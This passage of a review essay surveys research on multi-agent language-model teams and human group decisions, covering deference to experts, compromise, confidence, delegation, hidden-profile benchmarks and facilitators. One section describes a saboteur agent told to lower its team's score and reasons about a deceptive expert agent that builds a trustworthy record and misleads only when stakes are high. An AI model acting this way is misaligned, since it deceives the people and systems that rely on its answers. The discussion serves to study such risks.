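Pappu and colleagues tested whether models behave like the human groups. Each team had four agents running on one or both of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered alone, then discussed the task for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers determined the team's answer.

In two of the tasks, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a yacht fire at sea. The error is the total number of places by which the items are off from their positions in an official ranking, and a random ranking would score about 75. In the third task, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the facts that every agent has point to a wrong order. In the main version of each task, one agent received all the expert information, and the researchers either told the team which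 agent that was or left the team to find out.

| Task (average error, lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Comparing the columns separates failure to identify the expert from failure to follow the expert. If a team does badly only because it can't identify the expert, naming the expert should bring its error down to the expert's own. Any error above that comes from not following the expert. Naming the expert made no difference on the moon task and removed about one point out of ten on the sea task. It helped more on the student president task, but that team still did much worse than its expert. Talking doesn't in itself cause the loss, since four fully informed agents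 did about as well as one (last column).

The teams did worse even though the prompt told every agent to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid compromising. Pappu and colleagues then used a program to search for a better prompt on the moon task. The best prompt told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly, and it reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The researchers conclude that the prompt's wording isn't the main problem. But the new wording removed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, which suggests that these agents could defer when the instruction was blunt enough.

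In the transcripts, agents proposed compromises instead of deferring to the expert. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert argued that a heating unit should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called the argument valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in about 30 conversations per task, all with the expert named. Teams whose members proposed more compromises scored further below their expert on the moon task (a correlation of 0.55) and the student president task (0.69), and teams whose members deferred more scored closer to their expert. Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions. None of these patterns was statistically significant on the sea task. Each set of conversations includes teams running on different models, so differences between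 the models could explain part of the correlations.

This kind of compromise needs a middle position. In a ranking, an agent can move a heating unit halfway up the list, but most exam questions have no answer halfway between options B and C.

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents. On all three tasks, larger teams fell further behind their expert, whether or not they knew who the expert was. The researchers attribute this to additional agents diluting the expert's input. The final vote also contributes, because a lone expert holds half the votes in a team of two but only an eighth in a team of eight, and so has to persuade many more agents to win.

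### What the 41% figure measures

The best-known result from this study is that teams fall short by between 6.3% and 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks. Except in mathematics, these teams were much stronger than those in the survival tasks, with members such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Pappu and colleagues calculate the shortfall as

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{team}}{\text{baseline}},$$

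where the baseline is the at-least-one-correct bound. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gives $(47.5 - 28)/47.5 = 41.1\%$. With the best single model as the baseline, it gives $(29 - 28)/29 = 3.4\%$. The difference is large on the other benchmarks too:

| Benchmark | Best model | At least one correct | Team, expert not named | Gap to the bound | Gap to the best model | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
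| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 86.5 | 91.8 | 86 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 88.8 | 76 | 14.4% | 2.6% | 83 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 62.3 | 51 | 18.1% | 1.9% | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 47.5 | 28 | 41.1% | 3.4% | 36 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 79.0 | 63 | 20.3% | 14.3% | 75 |

On four of the five benchmarks, a team that wasn't told which member was best came within two points of its best model. With only 100 questions per benchmark, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is even encouraging for discussion, because the team nearly matched GPT-5 although the other three models each got at most 15% of the questions right alone. The weaker models apparently often adopted GPT-5's answers.

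Mathematics is the exception, although its answers should be among the easiest to demonstrate. The best member was GPT-4o-mini, and two of the others, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, got fewer than 40% of the questions right when working alone. Members this weak may be unable to recognise a correct solution. The format also seems to have mattered, because the same team scored 70% with the standard debate loop and 71% when agents could choose to stay silent.

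The abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that hadn't been told. When the researchers named the expert, losses ranged from 3.7% on SimpleQA to 24.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Those teams beat their best single model on four benchmarks and were half a point behind it on the fifth. In a summary for general readers, Pappu and colleagues explain the baseline for these losses more clearly, as the accuracy that teams could have reached "by simply trusting whichever member was right".

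How the researchers chose the expert also limits what these results show. For each question, they used the answer key to pick a member that had answered correctly, choosing at random if there were several. If nobody was right, they named the model with the best overall accuracy as the expert. In the SimpleQA prompt, they also stated that the expert's answer was known to be correct, which was false on the 38% of questions that no member got right.

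This condition tests whether agents use a pointer to the right answer when they get one. They nearly always did on SimpleQA, but often didn't on Humanity's Last Exam. The condition doesn't show how well a real team could do, since nobody has the answer key in advance. The researchers also didn't test telling agents which model is strongest overall, which a developer is more likely to know. The third prediction fails on the survival rankings, which were tested with small and now old models. It remains largely untested in its original form on the benchmarks, but the teams there mostly came close to their best member without any help.

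### Influence goes to confident agents

If nobody names an expert, something else has to determine whom the group follows. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied this with a standard model of how opinions spread. Agent $i$ starts with a belief $s_i$, a set of probabilities over the possible answers. After each round, its new belief is

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big].$$

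Here $\gamma_i$ is the agent's stubbornness, meaning how strongly its starting belief continues to influence it, $\alpha_i$ is the share of its current belief that it keeps, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. If beliefs settle, the group's final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, $\sum_j \pi_j s_j$, where $\pi_j$ measures agent $j$'s influence.

Bause and colleagues found that these weights change from question to question. If they didn't, discussion would be no more than a weighted vote. Their groups had five agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two older Qwen models, usually with different roles or styles of speaking. Influence went mainly to relatively confident agents, and stubborn agents had the most. More competent agents also tended to have more influence, and the groups often did better than an average of their starting beliefs. But an agent's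 role, such as doctor or careless student, could also change its influence.

Following the most confident agent can help or hurt a group. Suppose five agents choose among four answers. One puts 90% of its belief on the right answer, while the other four each put 15% on it and 60% on the same wrong answer. The average belief is 30% for the right answer and 49% for the wrong one, so averaging fails and following the most confident agent succeeds. If the confident agent is instead the one who is wrong, following it gives a wrong answer where averaging would give the right one. Bause and colleagues prove that following confidence beats a fixed average only if the gain from finding the better agent outweighs both the harm from choosing wrongly and the loss of varied opinions.

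Pairs of people who combine their judgments by confidence have a similar problem. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs tried to detect an odd visual target. A pair beat its better member only if the weaker one was at least 40% as sensitive. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the loss in unequal pairs disappeared when partners reported their confidence through a non-verbal system instead of talking, but well-matched partners gained less this way than from free conversation.

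### Delegating part of a vote

Delegation lies between voting and full deference. In liquid democracy, a voter can vote or hand the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) applied this idea to repeated answers from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each of 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, they divided 128 answers into 16 sets of eight and treated each set as one voter. A voter keeps its whole vote if its eight answers all agree, but if they split four to four, it keeps about 64% and passes the rest to voters with similar reasoning. The answer with the most votes after delegation wins.

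Delegation got 42.2% of the questions right, compared with 40.7% for a plain majority. At least one voter was right on 44.7%, so delegation achieved more than a third of the possible improvement over the majority. All of the gain came from deciding when a voter should give up part of its vote. Attempts to direct those votes towards better voters did not help, and in 11 of 25 versions they lowered accuracy.

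Following the one voter with the best record did much worse, at 35.8%. A track record can help only when voters differ in expertise, and these voters were all samples from the same model. Following one of them also lost the benefit of voting.

### How a system could know whom to trust

Agents respond to stated track records. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small models, including Qwen3.5-9B, messages with different descriptions of their sources. In all three, a stated record of reliability affected the agents' preferences more than a professional title did. The record is the more sensible cue to follow, provided it is accurate. An agent can't check a record it reads in its prompt, so the record should come from the system that runs the group, not from the agent it describes.

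A record also needs many scored questions to be useful. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 70%, with independent errors. The better agent has only about a 70% chance of being ahead after 20 questions, and about a 94% chance after 100. Even then, an overall record doesn't show which questions the weaker agent gets right.

Confidence can vary from question to question, so it is better suited to finding those cases, but only if it is calibrated. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. Sakai and colleagues asked their model to judge whether its own answers were true, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. Agreement among its repeated answers was more useful.

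Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents both to report their confidence accurately and to take account of other agents' confidence. For an answer that is right ($z=1$) or wrong ($z=0$), an agent that states confidence $w$ receives a reward proportional to

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w).$$

This penalizes overconfidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time scores −0.61 on average if it states 0.7, but −0.93 if it states 0.95. Zhu and colleagues also began debates with a more varied set of answers. Their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. In the martingale argument, debate makes no progress on average because every answer counts equally. Zhu and colleagues' debates can make progress because right answers tend to come with higher confidence and so count for more. The training needs questions with known answers,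 though, and calibration on those may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes methods that start a debate only when confidence signals suggest that it is needed. Skipping debate when the first answers are confident would save computation, but it would also leave confident mistakes uncorrected.

When a group can check an answer directly, it doesn't need to decide which agent to trust. If a program passes a sound set of tests, it doesn't matter which agent wrote it. Agents' track records and confidence matter most when no such check exists, which is also when it is hardest to discover that the group has trusted the wrong agent.

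### When the trusted member is wrong or deceptive

Deference is risky because the other members cannot outvote the trusted member's mistakes. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) discusses an example by Caragiannis and Micha in which the group is right only if all of its few "star" voters are right. The more star voters there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a mistake and the group gets the wrong answer.

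Pappu and colleagues suggest that the habit of compromise may help protect teams from sabotage. In a separate test on the moon and sea tasks, they gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to lower the team's score. No other agent had expert information. The teams' performance barely fell, perhaps because averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. But there were only three runs per condition, and an agent that ranks the most useful items last is easy to distrust. The researchers also never told the team that the saboteur was its expert, which would have been a better test of the risks of deference. Agents prompted to copy the expert exactly would probably fail that test.

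A simple calculation shows how much deception a group can tolerate. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and four other agents are right 60% of the time, all with independent errors. Following the expert gives 90%, while a simple majority gives 78.6%. Now let the expert deliberately give the wrong answer on a share $q$ of questions. A group that follows it gets all of those wrong, but a majority vote still gets 47.5% of them right. Deference is better on average if

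$$0.9(1-q) > 0.786(1-q) + 0.475q,$$

which holds as long as $q$ is below about 19%.

That is a generous margin, but it holds only if all questions matter equally. A deceptive expert could build an excellent record by answering routine questions correctly, and mislead the group only when the stakes are high. The record would be accurate but wouldn't help the group predict the deception. For the most important answers, a group therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the expert's reputation.

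Reading the discussion may not reveal misplaced trust either. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers during debate, this early answer already matched the new one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed may have justified a choice the agent had already made.

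## Do models share the facts that only one of them holds?

Following the best-informed member works only if that member knows enough to answer, and no member does when each holds a different part of the evidence. The fourth prediction is that voting will fail in this case, and that discussion will help only if members share the facts that they alone hold. Research on human groups supports both parts of the prediction. Groups of models fail in much the same way, but they recover far more easily once their members share those facts.

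### Why people discuss what everyone already knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden profile. Groups of four students read about three invented candidates for student president and met to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose A.

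In the other groups, each member read about all four of A's faults but only two of A's eight strengths. In one version, each member also read about all of B's strengths but only one of B's faults. B therefore looked better to most members, although together they had all the facts in A's favor. Only 18% of the groups with split facts chose A. Discussion strengthened the bias in this version, where 61% of the members preferred B before the meeting and 75% did afterwards, even though the researchers had warned the students that their information might differ.

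Stasser and Titus explain this with what they call biased sampling. A fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member mentions any fact they know with probability $p$. In a group of $n$, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.3, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up in a group of four and a 92% chance in a group of seven, while a fact that one member knows has a 30% chance in both. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

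Groups may also favor shared facts for a social reason. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members think better of each other's abilities when they hear facts they already know. Leaders and experts, who have less need to impress, bring up more unshared facts.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on shared facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) studied groups of three that tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the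 amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even though all members were given the same preferences and paid for choosing well. This result answers the possible objection that a student who prefers B isn't making a mistake, since nothing proves that A is the right president.

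More discussion may not be enough for people to solve a hidden profile. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants study their own partial information and then read the record of a discussion that contained every fact. They still hardly ever solved it. So a group can fail because the facts never come up, or because its members don't give them enough weight.

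### Telling the group that an answer exists

As mentioned earlier, groups of people dwell less on shared facts when they think a task has a provable answer, and this belief can also improve their decisions. In Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they didn't. When the critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence found the murderer, compared with 35% of the others.

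Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on models, although it would take only a sentence in a prompt. One of Li and colleagues' published evacuation prompts states that only one location is correct and offers a dollar for choosing it, so agents have little reason to treat the choice as a matter of taste. But the prompt doesn't state that the group has enough evidence to find the right location, which is the belief that Stasser and Stewart varied.

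### Four facts that are useless alone

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 hidden profiles. In the evacuation task described earlier, the facts that all four agents share make West City and East Town look better than North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

| Agent | Its own fact | What the agent can conclude alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge to West City | The bridge is still usable |
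| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The river will rise, but perhaps not enough to matter |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town | The tunnel is probably open |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | There is a fire somewhere |

The first two facts together rule out West City and the last two rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by its driveway. If the group discusses only the first two, it may switch from West City to East Town, which is also wrong.

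In Steiner's terms, sharing these facts is a conjunctive task, because the group fails if even one agent doesn't mention its fact. If each agent mentions its fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all four facts come up only 41% of the time. In a group of seven where each agent holds one necessary fact, all seven come up 21% of the time. Each agent also has little indication that its own fact matters, since the fact doesn't settle the question alone and nobody has told the agent that the others don't have it.

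### How much discussion recovers

Li and colleagues wrote three of the 65 tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, mostly in groups of four. After discussion, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right option, compared with 80.7% of agents that had all the facts from the start.

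Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents were right, which is worse than guessing among three options. This matches the first half of the prediction, but the researchers chose the tasks for this property. The share of the gap that discussion closed is more informative.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a dozen models on the same benchmark, including two DeepSeek models from 2026. The table shows the percentage of members that chose the right option. The last column gives the gain from discussion as a share of the gap between the "before" and "all facts" columns.

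| Group | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same 3 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 65 | 18.5 | 39.5 | 88.1 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 65 | 15.8 | 47.4 | 93.3 | 41% |

On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted, people were worse at using a full set of facts but better at getting facts from each other. The newer DeepSeek models perform very well with a full set of facts but lose most of that performance when the facts are split among them.

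Models that reasoned well on their own did not always pool facts well in a group. In Li and colleagues' tests, the three Gemini 2.5 models were among the best at pooling. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. In the transcripts, agents in successful groups noticed new information and asked for more, while agents in unsuccessful groups agreed with the first plausible proposal.

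Larger groups gained less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and 1 in groups of seven. The decline is probably uneven because the three largest sizes had only five tasks each. The overall decline fits the conjunctive calculation, because each extra agent holds another fact the group needs. The result therefore doesn't show that adding agents would hurt if they held no essential facts.

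### Where the facts get stuck

More discussion didn't solve the problem of unshared facts. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored highest, 23%, with 15 rounds and 13% with 20, although the margins of error overlap. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised the score to 37%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 47%, still well below the 73% they reached when given all the facts.

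Li and colleagues then compared four procedures on 18 of the tasks, to find out whether agents fail to bring out facts or fail to use them:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program adds everything each agent knows to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

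With forced disclosure (last row), both models almost always found the right answer. They can evidently use the facts, so the main problem is that they don't share them. People differ in this respect if Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt are right that a full exchange rarely helps them. The comparison isn't exact, because the human participants studied their own information first and had time to form a preference, whereas the agents in HiddenBench see everyone's facts before any discussion.

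In the exchange-then-decide protocol, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Agents don't have to disclose everything, and the protocol doesn't tell them that their information differs. Asking for a reason against the leading option is probably important because the shared facts in a hidden profile favour that option, so an agent that looks for an objection is likely to find its own unshared fact.

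However, the scores in the first row of the table look too low. On the whole benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55%, and GPT-4.1's results for groups of three and four imply a score of about 34%. Unusually hard tasks may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 67% on the three hand-written tasks, which would give it at least 11% on any set of 18 that includes them, yet its baseline here is 4.3%. The settings must have differed. Relative to the benchmark-wide scores, forced disclosure still adds more than 40 points for both models, and the short protocol adds about 46 for GPT-4.1 but only 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

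A stricter test of the prediction would record which facts came up in each ordinary discussion and compare the successful groups with the rest, as Winquist and Larson did for people. Forced disclosure shows that bringing out the facts is enough for these models to succeed, but not that it is necessary.

### Does it help to appoint a dissenter?

If groups agree too early, an obvious remedy is to tell someone to disagree. Li and colleagues told between none and all of the four agents in a group to take an adversarial stance:

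| Model | No dissenters | Best result | Dissenters in the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.3% | 58.3% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0% | 36.1% | 2 or 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 77.8% | 3 |

A single dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The models that did badly without dissent gained the most from it. The gains are probably smaller than they look, because the experiment used only three tasks and the table shows the best of five group compositions for each model. Adding a dissenter is risky if the developer doesn't know how the model behaves in groups.

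The human evidence is also mixed. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with a procedure in which members acted as advocates. The advocates brought up more facts, both shared and unshared, and with practice they mentioned more of the unshared ones. But practice did not significantly improve their decisions.

Genuine disagreement doesn't always help either. In one version of their experiment, Stasser and Titus gave half of each group facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C. They expected the conflict to lead members to A. Only 2 of 17 groups chose A, compared with 5 of 21 when the facts consistently favoured B. All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who preferred it from the start. Members who argue for different wrong options may never discuss the facts that support the right one.

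### What an agent has to say

The evacuation facts matter only in combination, so it isn't enough for agents to report their conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* gives a simpler example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. The agents need to exchange the names of the connectors to find out whether they match, because exchanging the estimates gives them no new information.

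The paper measures this loss as

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U).$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $S$ is the shared information, $U$ is all the private evidence and $P^*$ is the set of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly. $H$ is the uncertainty remaining about the answer. For the connectors, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the loss is one bit. In a larger task of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported their probabilities perfectly, so better reasoning by each agent would not have helped.

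Agents can share probabilities instead of facts without losing information if each agent's evidence bears on the answer independently and the group knows how to combine the probabilities. Suppose three sensors are each right 70% of the time, all three indicate that a machine has failed, and failure had a 50% chance beforehand. Each sensor alone makes the odds of failure 7 to 3. Multiplying the three gives odds of 343 to 27, or a probability of 93%, whereas averaging the three reports would give only 70%. When the evidence isn't independent, agents may need to share the facts themselves.

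An agent may also not know which of its facts matter until somebody asks. In another test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 repair decisions and another knew the error code to look up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). The Qwen3.5 models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the code, and all 100 when the second agent sent the code first. This advantage disappeared when the whole table fitted into one compressed message. It also depends on the second agent sending the code, which it failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges between Gemma agents.

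Complete messages don't guarantee a correct answer either. When Qwen3.5-27B received a compressed table with 1,024 entries, it misread 3 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right after the researchers let it reason at greater length.

### Choosing who speaks next

Most experiments let agents speak in a fixed order. Babu and colleagues instead use a controller that reads the discussion and decides what should happen next. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller then chooses one of four requests:

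- Challenge the leading option.
- Explain a disagreement.
- Offer a new fact.
- Add facts as someone who has said little so far.

The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least. The controller has no access to the private facts.

Across 12 models, groups under a simple rule-based controller answered 83% of tasks correctly, compared with 26% for groups that spoke in a fixed order. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the controller raised accuracy from 43% to 100%. Groups under the controller also scored an average of 13 points higher than agents that had all the facts from the start but didn't discuss them. Some of the small models seem to do better when they get the facts a few at a time.

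These gains require much more computation. Before each message, the system tries the possible requests in parallel, lets all the agents update their beliefs and compares the results. The scores for controlled groups and for the other groups also probably don't cover the same tasks, because the first are all multiples of 1/45, while the second fit the benchmark's 65 tasks.

When requests were removed one at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to the agent that had said least, and second most without the request for new facts. Removing the request for challenges had a modest effect, and removing the request to explain disagreements sometimes helped. This may explain the mixed results for appointed dissenters. In a hidden profile, a group mainly needs to hear from its quiet members, and an objection helps only if it gets them to speak.

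### Right answers from a wrong record

A group that gets the right answer may still have pooled its facts badly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, using medical cases and disaster reports. They divided the facts among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and added false statements to the shared information. Averaged over seven models and three sets of tasks, the groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but they identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts of the case.

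Groups could show one of the two abilities without the other because a question usually depends on only some of the facts. A group can correctly answer a question about the north side of a disaster area while its record still contains a false report about the east side, but the error matters when someone later asks about the east. Wan and colleagues had models write broader treatment plans from records that still contained false statements, and 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the true facts.

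GPT-5 had one of the largest gaps, with 86.2% of answers correct but only 10.9% of unreliable agents identified. The shared information was enough to answer these medical cases, so a high score didn't require pooling. A control without false information is more relevant to hidden profiles. Splitting entirely true facts among the agents lowered the quality of the reconstructed record by about 34%, but accuracy on the questions by only 7% to 12%. Benchmarks that score only the answer therefore underestimate how much information a group has lost.

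Wan and colleagues' remedy, ReGround, has the group settle conflicts between sources before answering. The group looks for the source with the least support from the others, checks each shared statement against the remaining sources, and answers from the corrected record. This improved all three scores for every model, though accuracy on the questions rose by only about a sixth on average. The main tests had exactly one misleading source, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice.

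### Models as facilitators for people

A model that fails to share its own facts might still help people share theirs. In Córdova, Chiang and colleagues' *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people chose among three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings shared with the whole group and two that nobody else saw. GPT-5 followed the chat but was not shown the ratings. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

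Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With GPT-5 as facilitator, 56.5% did, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups without a facilitator brought out an average of 1.7 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 2.3 when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group. When it wrote privately, they brought out 1.9, which was not a significant increase, so better sharing of facts can't easily explain why private facilitation worked equally well. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to be unanimous. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, some groups may have succeeded because facilitation won over the last member.

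A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five people choose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, and some had no help. GPT-4o got its groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. Neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final decision.

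The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o and intervened when the conversation seemed to need it, whereas GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The city task was also harder than the hiring task, because every member's own information favoured the same wrong city, while the hiring members' information pointed to different candidates.

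The hiring task also had a provable answer. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings and checked that they had understood, so once the ratings were shared, anyone could find the answer by counting. In the city task, the best choice depended on how people weighed weather against transport, so members who heard a new fact could still reasonably prefer their first choice. If that is why the results differ, facilitators should help most where members can recognise the right answer once they have the facts.

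## What works when no answer can be proved right?

In the city-choosing task from the previous section, members could hear every fact and still disagree, because nobody could show that weather should matter more than transport. Forecasts, quality ratings and policy questions have the same problem. The second prediction is that discussion adds little on such tasks, so members would do as well by voting independently, or by averaging their answers if the answers are numbers.

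What counts as a good answer depends on the task, though. Forecasters can aim for accuracy because events will show whether they were right. Essay grades can't be checked that way, so researchers usually measure whether models agree with human graders. If people remain divided over whether to introduce a basic income, readers need a fair account of the disagreement, which a group leaves out when it announces one answer. In *Deliberation and Group Disagreement*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter draw a similar distinction for groups of people. They argue that deliberation serves understanding better than voting does, but carries more risk of treating some members unfairly as sources of knowledge.

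### Averages, majorities and the Delphi method

An average is guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average. If $n$ members give estimates $x_i$ with average $\bar x$, and the true value is $\theta$, then

$$(\bar x-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three forecasters give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors average 0.117, while the squared error of their 70% average is 0.09. If they talk and all settle on 70%, their average squared error falls to 0.09, but the group's answer doesn't improve.

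A majority vote, as in Condorcet's theorem, exaggerates whichever way people already lean. Suppose 60% of people prefer option A, and random groups of three follow their majority. A group chooses A if all three members prefer it or exactly two do, which has a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

Kerr and colleagues compared majority rule with other ways of deciding, and for a 60% lean their formulas give these results:

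| How the group decides | Groups of 5 that choose A | Groups of 11 that choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the view of a random member | 60% | 60% |
| Follows the majority | 68% | 75% |
| Picks at random among all options with a supporter | 53% | 50% |

If 60% of individuals would choose option A, majority rule in groups of five raises that to 68%. Whether the groups are more biased depends on what unbiased people would choose. If the options are equally good and choices should split evenly, the bias grows from 10 points to 18. If A is the right answer, the same shift is an improvement. This helps explain why Kerr and colleagues found no clear pattern in the studies they reviewed. Groups were more swayed than individuals by money they had already spent and couldn't recover, for example, but slightly less prone to hindsight bias. The evidence was thin, and seven of the 15 biases had only one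 study each.

The same arithmetic helps explain group polarization, in which a group ends up with a more extreme position than its members' average, in the direction they already leaned. This can happen even if nobody hears a new argument. Groups of models have a similar problem when a system reports only the winning side of a policy question, which makes a mild preference look like a firm conclusion. Reporting the tally avoids this.

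The Delphi method tries to keep the useful part of discussion while reducing the pressure to agree. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and separately writes an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator summarises the estimates and the main arguments, including unusual ones, without naming anyone.
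3. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

Anonymity stops experts from deferring to rank, although they can still see what most of the others think. The method is slow. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and several hundred experts spent years on one assessment of five American nuclear plants.

### Does conferring improve a forecast?

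One result from research on people counts against the second prediction. In experiments that Joaquín Navajas and colleagues began publishing in 2018, people estimated quantities alone and then agreed on answers in small groups. Averaging the groups' answers gave better estimates than averaging many independent individual estimates.

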